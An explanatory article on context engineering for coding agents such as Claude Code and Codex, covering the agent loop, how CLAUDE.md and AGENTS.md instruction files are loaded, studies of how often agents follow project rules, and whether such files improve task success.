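# Context engineering and persistent instructions for coding agents in multi-step analytic work

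## What context engineering is and what a coding agent sees

Context engineering is the practice of choosing and maintaining the text that a language model receives at each step of a task, so that the model does what its user wants. It matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a command line, and read their output in a loop. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Programmers adopted them to fix bugs and write features, and people increasingly use them for whole data analyses, from cleaning the raw file to writing up the findings.

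This kind of analysis can take dozens of steps, and the user usually cares how the agent reached the answer as well as what the answer is. For example, they may want to know which rows the agent dropped, or whether it chose the statistical test before or after seeing the result. Most users cannot retrain the model, but they can change the text it receives and, to some extent, the program around it.

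### The agent loop

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it sees earlier text only if that text is sent again. Dex Horthy (2025) writes in *12 Factor Agents* that "LLMs are stateless functions". An ordinary program, called the harness, produces what looks like memory within a session. It builds the model's input, runs the model's tool calls and controls what stays in the input. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop of this kind, with some additional mechanisms for managing context.

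In an invented example, a folder holds survey.csv and a project instruction file, which is a text file (usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) that the harness loads when a session starts. The instruction file's only rule is to list every excluded row, with the reason, in exclusions.csv. The user asks for the average income in each region.

1. The harness assembles an input from its own standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the project instruction file and the user's question.
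2. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks for the first lines of survey.csv.
3. The harness runs the command. The model has only produced text; the harness turns that text into an action.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the input, and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The column names are now in view, and so is the fact that some incomes read −99, a common code for a missing answer. The model writes a script that filters and averages. The harness runs it and appends the output, and so on until the model returns a plain answer instead of a tool call.

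Horthy's version of this takes about ten lines of code, but working products add a good deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used a plain loop of reasoning, acting and observing as their main structure. Eleven of the 13 combined several patterns, for example by adding a cycle of generating, testing and repairing code. The agents had between zero and 37 tools.

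In the plain loop, the input only grows. Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and a model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window covers both input and output, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The harness then has to drop or summarise some of the content, which is called compaction.

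The total number of tokens the model processes grows faster than the input, because every call sends the history again. If a session opens with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the input reaches 110,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the model has processed nearly 3 million in total. Harnesses reduce the repeated processing by caching the part of the input that has not changed. Rombaut cites Fan and colleagues, who named the growth the "token snowball" and found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

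### What fills the window

Much of the input is in place before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation of a Claude Code session, gives sizes for several parts of this input. The table also includes the parts whose size depends on the project.

| What enters the window | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the harness maker's standing instructions | At the start | 4,200 tokens |
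| Environment: working directory, operating system and so on | At the start | 280 tokens |
| Names of tools from outside servers | At the start | 120 tokens |
| One-line descriptions of skill files | At the start | 450 tokens |
| Project instruction file | At the start | Whatever its author writes |
| User's messages | As the user sends them | Usually short |
| Files read and command output | At almost every step | From one line to a whole log |

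The four fixed-size parts total 5,050 tokens, about 2.5% of the simulation's 200,000-token window (not the limit of current models). Anthropic also lists a memory file, and the harness loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes.

The entry for outside tools is small because the harness loads their full descriptions only when a task needs them, according to Anthropic. Loading them all at once can use many tokens. The server that connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub has 35 tools whose descriptions take about 35,000 tokens, according to Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents*. That is roughly seven times the size of the four fixed parts combined, and a survey analysis may never use those tools.

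In data work, command output is likely to take up the most space in the context window. A carelessly written command can print an entire table, which then stays in the window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code avoids this with large databases by writing narrow queries, storing the results in files and looking at only the first or last lines.

### The term and its history

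That article, from September 2025, defines context engineering as "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while the model is running, and prompt engineering as writing and organising instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the definition of context engineering almost word for word and distinguishes the instruction from the "information environment". In the survey example, rewording the question would be prompt engineering, while giving the agent the survey's codebook and only ten lines of the data would be context engineering.

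*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes context engineering as an optimisation problem. A model with parameters θ assigns each possible output Y a probability P_θ(Y | C), given the context C. Someone using a finished model cannot change θ, so they look for the way of assembling C that gives the best expected output, subject to |C| ≤ L_max, where L_max is the size of the context window. The problem recurs at every step of an agent's work because the context is "repeatedly assembled, modified, compressed" (*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, 2026). The practice is less exact than the notation suggests. Nobody computes the optimum for a real session, and Horthy admits that he does not know the best way to give context to a model.

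Context engineering and prompt engineering also overlap. Chase (2025), in *The rise of "context engineering"*, treats prompt engineering as a part of context engineering and calls instructions about how an agent should behave "a bit of both". A project instruction file involves both because someone has to word it well and it takes up room in the context at every step. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, use the term much more broadly. They include the menus and sensors of the 1990s, on the grounds that designers were already translating human intentions into forms a machine could process. That seems fair as intellectual history, but it is less useful for deciding what to put in AGENTS.md.

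Sources disagree about who coined the term "context engineering". Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book in early release, credits Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, with coining it in a post of 19 June 2025. But the post, which Willison (2025) quotes, opens with "I really like the term", which suggests that the term already existed. *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (Kellogg, 2025) had already credited Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, based on *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published on 12 June.

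Horthy used the phrase earlier than either. The web version of *12 Factor Agents* is dated 3 April 2025 but contains later additions, so its date alone is weak evidence. A copy of the text from late April, *12 factor agents*, already has the sentence "Everything is context engineering." In Chroma's *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering* (2025), Horthy recalls that the interviewer, Jeff Huber, posted the same two words about two weeks after the April text, and Huber cannot remember whether he had copied them. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces the phrase to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside in early 2023, but quotes no post. The safest account is that the phrase was in use by April 2025, perhaps two years before that, and that Lütke and the researcher Andrej Karpathy made it popular in June.

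The early texts mostly addressed developers who were building their own agents. By February 2026, when the consultancy Thoughtworks published the memo *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), the audience had widened to include people who use a ready-made agent and fill in the slots its harness offers. The memo defines context engineering as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result".

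### Three means of steering

The Thoughtworks memo describes eight context slots in Claude Code and categorizes them by whether the harness, the model or a person decides to load them. For keeping an agent to a method, it is more useful to distinguish between text that is always loaded, text that is loaded on demand, and checks that run outside the model.

Always-loaded text, mainly the project instruction file, takes up part of the context window at every step. It always reaches the model, but the model may not follow it. On-demand text, such as a skill (a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent opens when a task calls for it), takes up about a line until the agent opens it, but the agent may fail to open it. A check outside the model, such as a hook (a command that the harness runs at a fixed point), uses little or no space in the window and runs every time, but it can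 enforce only what a program can test.

The rule about excluded rows could be one line in AGENTS.md, or a paragraph in a skill file on data cleaning, next to advice about codes like −99. It could also be a script that counts the rows before and after each cleaning step and stops the agent when exclusions.csv does not account for the difference. The script would catch a missing entry but not a bad reason, so a log that gives "outlier" as the reason for every row would pass. Rombaut similarly classes "always run tests before committing" in a CLAUDE.md file as configuration, and a loop that runs the tests itself as part of the harness.

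Some features fall in between. Claude Code has rules that the harness loads only after the agent opens files of a certain type, which saves room without relying on the model to look for them. These rules are still text instructions, which make a behaviour more likely, sometimes much more likely, but don't guarantee it. The Thoughtworks memo objects to claims that a piece of context will "ensure" some behaviour, because the result depends on how the model interprets it.

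### Success, adherence and consistency

Suppose the agent in the survey example filters out the rows marked −99, computes the regional averages correctly and reports them. A test that compares the averages with known values would pass, even though the agent never wrote exclusions.csv and so broke the only rule in the instruction file.

Judging a setup, meaning everything a user adds to steer the agent, takes more than one number. The success rate is the share of tasks whose result passes the tests, regardless of which rules the agent followed. Adherence is the share of occasions on which an instruction applied and the agent followed it. Consistency is how far repeated runs of the same task keep the same rules and reach the same result. A setup can do well on any of these measures and badly on another. An agent that leaves out the log in every run is consistent in breaking that rule. Another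 might keep the log properly in two runs but report different averages, because it dropped the −99 rows in one run and replaced the −99 values with the regional median in the other.

Much of the published evidence on coding agents concerns whether they complete their tasks. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench, has agents resolve real issues from GitHub projects and checks the results with tests. Success rates can hide an instruction's other effects. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which prompts that told agents to write more or fewer tests changed the share of resolved issues by at most 2.6 percentage points. Such an instruction could still matter to a team that wants the tests for later. Success is even harder to measure in data analysis, where often nobody has the right answer to test against. The user has to rely on how the agent worked and whether a second run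 would agree with the first.

### Why the length of a task matters

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 20-step run finishes without a mistake with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of runs contain at least one mistake. At 50 steps, only 36% of runs are error-free. For 90% of 20-step runs to be error-free, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. This is the "compounding errors" problem that led Yan to put context engineering at the core of reliability. The same calculation applies to a rule that comes up at every step. If the agent follows the rule 98% of the time, it will follow it throughout a 20-step run only about two times in three.

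Real steps are not independent, mainly because each output becomes part of every later input. If the agent mistakes −99 for a real income at step 3, the next 17 steps may each be sensible given what came before, and the averages will still be wrong. Failing runs also tend to get stuck. Among the studies that Rombaut reviews, Bouzenia and Pradel found that failing agents repeated the same actions without adapting, and Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12–82% longer than successful ones. Horthy reported in April 2025 that most builders had given up on loops of more than 10 to 20 turns, based on the models available then. Models also recall less accurately as the input grows.

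If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the share of runs with no mistakes can be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. If no run contains more than one mistake, the mistakes spread over 20 × 2% = 40% of runs and leave 60% clean. If they all fall in the same 2% of runs, the other 98% are clean. Assuming the steps are independent gives 67%, near the bottom of that range. When mistakes cluster, as they seem to, more runs are clean than the independence formula predicts, but the runs with mistakes contain more of them.

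The formula also leaves out that agents can recover from errors. When a script crashes, the error message is added to the model's input, and the model usually gets a chance to fix the script at the next step. But if the script drops rows without reporting it, the model gets no error message and starts the next step from a table that looks normal.

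## Writing project rules that an agent will follow

A rule in a project instruction file can fail because the harness never loaded it, or because it was in the model's context but the model didn't follow it. Loading problems are easier to find and fix, so it makes sense to rule them out before rewording the rule.

### How the file reaches the model

Claude Code and Codex both look for files with certain names, join their text and add it to the model's input. They differ in where and when they look.

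Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the working directory, which is the folder where the user launches it, and in every folder above that. According to Anthropic, it joins all the files it finds, starting with the outermost folder and ending with the working directory. A company-wide file, if there is one, comes before all of these, followed by the user's personal file for all projects. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file from a folder below the working directory only when the agent reads or edits a file in that folder.

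According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks for instruction files in each folder from the project root (normally the top folder of the Git repository) down to the working directory, and takes at most one from each. *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (2026) adds that Codex does this only once, at the start of the session.

The difference matters when a project keeps some rules in subfolders. Suppose the survey project from the previous section has a general instruction file in its top folder and another file, in a subfolder called cleaning, that explains the −99 code. If the user starts Codex in the top folder, it loads only the general file and may edit a script in the cleaning folder without seeing the rule about −99. Claude Code, started in the same place, would load that rule when it opened the script. Either program loads both files if the user starts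 it in the cleaning folder.

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| File it looks for | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md, or other names the user sets |
| Folders above the working directory | All of them | From the project root down, one file each |
| Folders below it | When the agent opens a file there | Not searched |
| Order in the input | Broadest first, nearest last | Broadest first, nearest last |
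| Local variant | CLAUDE.local.md, added after CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.override.md, read instead of AGENTS.md |
| Size limit | 4 MiB for each file loaded at launch; much less for files loaded later | 32 KiB for the project's files together |

Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches the limit. It starts at the root, so a very long general file can leave too little room for the specific ones nearest the work. The user can raise the limit in the configuration file, and OpenAI gives an example that doubles it.

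When two of these files contain conflicting rules, both rules are still in the context window, and the model has to choose between them. OpenAI's documentation says that nearer files override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Anthropic wrote in 2025 that files higher in the hierarchy "take precedence", but its current documentation says that Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules. It is therefore safer to remove a contradiction than to rely on the nearer file to override the other.

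Whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md has also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic still said that it did not. Version 2.1.277, which the web page *Claude Code Memory* dates to 18 September 2026, reads AGENTS.md by default when there is no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or any directory above it. A CLAUDE.local.md, the file for one person's private notes, counts as a CLAUDE.md, so someone who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from loading the shared rules on their own machine.

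If CLAUDE.md contains the import line `@AGENTS.md`, both old and new versions of the harness insert the text of AGENTS.md at launch. A sentence asking the agent to read AGENTS.md is less reliable, because the model might not open the file. Imports can chain up to four files deep. They help with organisation but don't save context space, since the harness loads every imported file.

Users can check which instruction files loaded. In Claude Code, `/context all` lists them, except those from subfolders. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list its active instruction sources. A quick check is worthwhile even when every file is in the right place, because harnesses have bugs. For example, *AGENTS.md is ignored*, an undated thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, includes a reply acknowledging an open issue with nested files not loading.

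### Deciding where an instruction belongs

Anthropic suggests adding to the file when the agent repeats a mistake or the user retypes a correction from the last session. This is a reasonable test of whether to write something down, and four more questions help decide where to put it.

1. **Does the agent need it in every session?** If it matters only for one kind of task, it belongs in a skill file. If it matters only for one part of the project, it belongs in that folder's instruction file or in a rule that loads with matching files. A wish about today's question can stay in the prompt.
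2. **Could the agent find it in the project?** The agent can read column names and folder layouts for itself, and a copy in the instruction file will go out of date. Some facts are easy to find but also easy to miss, and these deserve a short reminder.
3. **Could a script check it?** If so, it is worth writing the script. A line in the instruction file is still useful, because it lets the agent get the step right the first time instead of after a failed check.
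4. **Would one breach spoil the work?** If so, text is not enough, however good the wording. The user needs a hook or a file permission that blocks the action, or a gate where a person gives approval.

Applied to the survey project, the questions give results like these:

| Instruction | What decides it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes are in euros | The codebook says so, and the agent will read it to find the column | Nowhere |
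| −99 means a missing answer | The codebook says so, but missing it would ruin the averages | One line in the project instruction file |
| List excluded rows in exclusions.csv | A script can compare row counts | One line, plus the script |
| How to draw the regional maps | Several steps, and few sessions need them | A skill file |
| Never change survey.csv | One breach spoils the work | A read-only file, plus one line |
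| Choose the statistical test before seeing results | One breach spoils the work, and a script can judge it only in part | A gate where a person approves the plan |

Anthropic's advice on whether to describe project layout in CLAUDE.md is not quite consistent. Its documentation lists layout among the facts to keep there, but Claude Code's checkup command, `/doctor`, proposes cutting directory layouts and architecture overviews because the agent can work them out. `/doctor` keeps pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. Its approach is better, at least for a project small enough to explore in a few commands.

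### What people put in these files

Most instruction files do not follow that principle. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public repositories. Of these files, 75.9% contained testing procedures, 70.8% contained implementation details such as coding conventions, and 68.1% described the architecture. Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% covered performance.

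The files were typically short, with a median length of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and 336 for Codex. Individual files varied widely, though. The file for one Python bioinformatics library had 21 lines in three sections, while another project's had 329 lines in 74 sections. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also scored the files with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long sentences and long words, and found them "difficult" to "fairly difficult". These scores suggest that the people who maintain the files may find them hard to read, but they are probably not a good measure of how hard the files are for language models.

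Much of the text in such files does not tell the agent to do anything specific. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from similar files. It classed 69% as explicit and 59% as both explicit and actionable, meaning that they asked for a concrete step an agent could take. Background can be useful without being an instruction, but nobody can say whether an agent followed it.

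### How often agents follow the rules in real projects

Voria and colleagues then compared the rules with the agents' later work. They matched 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those versions were in force. The agents were again Claude Code, Codex and Copilot.

The researchers automated most of the process so they could check thousands of different rules. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, picked out the instructions and kept only those that would leave a trace in the changed files. This step removed "Run the linter", since the files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. For each of the remaining 6,552 instructions, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten invented pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted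 a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of at least one other script. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions. About half of these had no commits that touched the relevant type of file, so the final results cover 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks.

Mean adherence across instructions was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where they applied, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% only some of the time.

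Small samples explain some of this split, but not all of it. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which forces the score to 0% or 100%. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently at each commit, an instruction with three commits would have a 28% chance of scoring 0% or 100% (0.6³ + 0.4³), and one with five commits would have a 9% chance. Among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% actually scored 0% or 100%.

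Faulty scripts are a more serious worry. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) faithfully implemented their rule. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a rule said to name output tables by region, "for example north_income.csv", the script might require a file with exactly that name and then report a breach in every commit. Scripts also erred the other way, and 62.3% of those accepted reported success when a commit contained nothing relevant to the rule. The researchers excluded most such cases by file type, but a commit can change the right type of file and still be irrelevant to the rule.

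Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect of these errors on the average. Both errors also tend to produce the same result every time, so they probably inflate the number of rules that agents appear to always or never follow. The scripts also compared whole files, so they could count violations that were there before the agent made any changes. It seems safe to conclude that agents ignored a sizeable minority of rules altogether, but the true share could easily be 25% or 45%.

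The results differed by type of instruction. These are the categories with at least 15 instructions checked:

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean adherence | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
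| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Management | 24 | 44.6% | 0% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Maintenance | 15 | 85.3% | 100% |

Most of these differences are shaky. Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained significant when the researchers required three or five commits per instruction. Development process, which includes rules about commit messages and branches, had a low average throughout, but the number of instructions in that category fell from 50 to 7 under the stricter requirement. If the low average is real, it is bad news for analysts, because their rules are often about the order of work.

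Mean adherence was 66.0% for Copilot (median 100%), 52.2% for Claude Code (median 66.7%) and 51.2% for Codex (median 100%). Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained under the stricter requirements, but its lead over Codex did not. The products' users also write different kinds of rules for different kinds of projects, so the gap does not show that Copilot is better at following rules. The comparison is between products, not model versions. The commits came from AIDev, a dataset that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues were already using in 2025, so many of them are probably the work of models much less capable than those of December 2026.

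Still, the split suggests a quick way to audit a file. If most rules work either almost always or almost never, checking three recent sessions for each rule will find most of the ones that have no effect. Checking only five rules out of forty reveals very little about the other thirty-five.

### A controlled test of length, position, splitting and contradiction

An agent may appear to follow a project rule when it would have done the same thing without the rule. For example, it may name functions in a certain style because the existing code does. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) avoided this problem by testing a rule that agents would not follow by accident, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

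McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, in which the agents wrote or changed 16,050 functions across five tasks. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and smaller sets used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. McMillan varied four features of the instruction files but kept the rule itself the same.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
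| Position of the rule in 250 lines | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Splitting | One file; with AGENTS.md; with two nested files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a detectable effect. The evidence that there is no effect is stronger for length and contradiction, where McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and splitting, the experiment could rule out differences larger than about six percentage points, but not smaller ones.

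The contradiction result is surprising, since the second file told the agent to put no such comments inside functions. The order of the instructions may explain it. McMillan imported AGENTS.md at the top of CLAUDE.md, so the contradicting text came before the rule about markers. A contradiction after the rule might do more damage, but the experiment did not test that.

The task affected adherence much more than the layout of the files did. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when building a new dashboard but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. The model also mattered. With the same file and project, Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of the harness with different thinking settings, and in a quarter of its trials it asked a question instead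 of writing code. The adherence rates from this experiment probably won't carry over to other rules, projects or models.

An agent's statements about a rule are a poor guide to whether it follows the rule. In about 10% of the main sessions, the agent explicitly mentioned the rule about markers, but in those sessions it still left the marker out of 28% of the functions.

### Adherence falls as the agent writes more

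In McMillan's data, the odds of the agent adding the marker fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote in a session. This was the largest effect in the data, but the experiment was not designed to measure it. McMillan noticed it while analysing the results and says that others need to replicate it.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 5.6% fall in the odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points. For example, if an agent follows a rule 95% of the time at first, the odds are 19 to 1. After 15 more functions, they would be 19 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 8 to 1, or about 89%. If the agent started at 68%, close to what McMillan observed with a 250-line file, compliance would fall to 47% over the same 15 functions.

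This assumes a constant decline, which McMillan says did not happen. In sessions with any omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function, and after that the agent followed the rule about 55% of the time. One of the three longer tasks had no overall downward trend. In the dashboard task, the odds of following the rule fell by about 17% per function, but nearly all of the decline was in component files. The share of marked functions in those files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while the share in page and layout files stayed high throughout. So the decline may depend as much on what the agent was writing as on how long it had been working.

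These sessions also had a single request and no follow-up. Longer sessions add other problems, including rules that disappear when the harness summarises the history. For a rule that applies repeatedly, it is therefore better to check the agent's work at intervals, for example by running the row-count script after each cleaning step instead of once at the end.

McMillan's agents followed one rule intermittently, whereas Voria and colleagues found rules that agents followed always or never. Scoring methods could explain some of the difference. Voria and colleagues gave each commit a pass or a fail, so a strict script would have failed an agent that marked 15 functions out of 16. About two-thirds of McMillan's sessions with the rule in place contained at least one omission, so a pass-or-fail score for the whole session would have counted many good but imperfect sessions as breaches.

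### Why files keep growing

Instruction files rarely get shorter. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Rewrites that removed at least 75% of a file accounted for two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared. In the 52 files where Chakrabarti could compare growth before and after a rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after.

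Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule. Adding one takes little effort and is usually a response to a mistake that has just happened, so deleting it risks bringing the mistake back. Testing does not help much, because rules can overlap. Suppose one rule is to treat −99 as missing and another is to drop negative incomes. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both makes the averages wrong. To be certain, someone would have to test every combination of rules, and 39 rules have 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

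The histories fit this account fairly well. The chance that someone deletes a given rule falls as the rule gets older, whereas it should rise if rules mainly went out of date. Chakrabarti estimates that this chance halves roughly every three commits, and that about three-quarters of rules are never individually deleted.

The proposed remedy is to record the reason for each rule in a comment that the maintainer sees and the working agent does not. Chakrabarti tested this in simulations where one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, maintained a set of instructions for another copy of itself over 51 rounds, learning only from reports of failures. Without comments, the final set was 211% larger than a reference set of instructions. With comments, it was 1.4% larger, and the working model satisfied the same share of the hidden requirements, 44%. The simulations used short writing tasks with rules like "use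 exactly four paragraphs", which are very different from data analysis.

A smaller test used 11 cases from real repositories. With reconstructed comments to consult, Claude Sonnet 5 pruned the files to an average of 92 instructions, and the working model then satisfied 44.2% of the requirements. When it pruned without comments, the figure was 37.6%. Chakrabarti reports this kind of gain as a 17.7% improvement relative to the pruned or rewritten alternatives. The original files averaged 111 instructions and scored 42.1%, so pruning with comments gained only about two percentage points over leaving the files alone. The projects' own rewrites, which cut the files to 27 instructions, lowered the score to 37.5%. Chakrabarti suspects they threw out rules the projects still needed.

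Chakrabarti asks why instruction files have no comments yet, but Claude Code already has something close. It removes HTML comments that stand on their own lines before it passes a CLAUDE.md to the model. A rule in the survey project could look like this:

```
- Treat -99 in the income column as missing.
<!-- Added after the agent averaged -99 as a real income.
     Delete when the survey firm's cleaned export replaces survey.csv. -->
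```

The note takes up no space in the context window, but an agent that opens the file to edit it can still see the note. It also records when the rule can be removed, which is the detail people are most likely to forget.

A careful way to prune a file that has grown long is to start with what is plainly wrong, such as references to files that no longer exist and rules that contradict each other. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for these and proposes edits. The next candidates are facts that the agent can read in the project, followed by procedures that could move to a skill file. Rules whose reasons no longer apply can be deleted. Rules with no recorded reason are harder to judge, but the project's Git history sometimes shows which mistake prompted them. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from any automatic pruning.

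### How short the file needs to be

Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence", but it gives no data to support that limit. McMillan found no such effect between 25 and 500 lines, and the Bayes factor makes a small sample an unlikely explanation for that result.

McMillan measured adherence to one very simple rule as the text around it grew, so the experiment does not show whether an agent can follow all the rules in a 500-line file equally well. Two benchmarks that Chakrabarti cites, FollowBench and WildIFEval, give some reason to doubt it, because models did worse as the number of requirements on a single answer increased. Those benchmarks are not a perfect match, since most rules in a project file don't apply at any given step. Nobody seems to have tested a long file full of rules that often apply together, which is the case that matters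 most here.

So the main reasons to keep files short are token use and maintenance. McMillan estimates that 250 lines take up two or three thousand tokens, which the harness resends at every step. Long files also collect contradictions and outdated facts, and people stop reading them. These are good reasons to prune, but they don't justify cutting a useful rule to get from 230 lines to 200. Even a well-kept file may not make the agent more successful at its tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness in three Python repositories.

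### Turning weak rules into checkable ones

Voria and colleagues recommend stating one concrete behaviour per rule, in the imperative, and avoiding qualifiers such as "when appropriate". They also recommend rules that leave a trace in the project's files when followed. Anthropic asks for instructions "concrete enough to verify" and gives the example of replacing "Test your changes" with "Run `npm test` before committing". The replacement is clearer, but it is still hard to check afterwards by Voria and colleagues' standard, because running the tests may leave no trace. Adding "and save the output to test_log.txt" would create a record.

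In the survey project, the same approach gives:

| Weak rule | Checkable rule | What a script can check |
|---|---|---|
| Handle missing data appropriately | Treat −99 in the income column as missing. Do not fill in missing incomes. | The cleaned table has no −99 and as many missing incomes as expected |
| Document exclusions | For each row you remove, add its ID and a reason code from reasons.txt to exclusions.csv. | Every missing ID appears once, with a valid code |
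| Be careful with the raw data | Never write to survey.csv. Save new tables in the derived folder. | The file is identical to the original |
| Check your joins | After each join, add the row counts before and after to row_counts.csv. | Each join in the scripts has an entry, and the counts match |
| Don't fish for significant results | Commit plan.md, naming the outcome, the test and the exclusion rules, before you create anything in the results folder. | The Git history has the plan first |

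McMillan did not vary the wording of the rule, so that experiment does not show how much more often an agent follows the versions in the middle column. A more certain advantage of those versions is that the user can check whether the agent followed them.

The rewriting can also lose part of the original meaning. The exclusions script still can't check whether the reason for an exclusion is a good one. The last rule has a bigger gap, because the Git history can show that the agent committed plan.md before saving any results, but the agent might have first run three different tests on the command line and saved none of them. Someone has to check the harness's command log to rule that out.

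## Whether project instruction files improve results

An agent can follow every rule in its instruction file and still do no better at the task. Researchers measure the effect on results by comparing an agent's success rate on the same tasks with and without a file. On ordinary software projects, they have mostly found no clear gain, and they disagree about whether a file saves time and money. The more convincing gains come from settings where the text gave the agent information it could not easily find itself.

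### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with the small open model Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents worked on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 11 popular Python repositories. None of those repositories has an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers added 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories that have one.

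The researchers built the new tasks from past pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Many of these had vague descriptions and no tests, so a coding agent wrote new descriptions and tests. The researchers then read every task and, in 25 of them, loosened tests that were too strict, such as those that required one particular error message.

Each agent attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with a file it had generated using its harness's setup command and, on the new tasks only, once with the developers' file. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

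| Tasks | File | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| New tasks | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| New tasks | Generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| New tasks | Developers' | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

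Generated files lowered the average by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. If developers' files had no effect, chance would still produce a gain that large 21% of the time. The only significant difference was that developers' files outperformed generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038).

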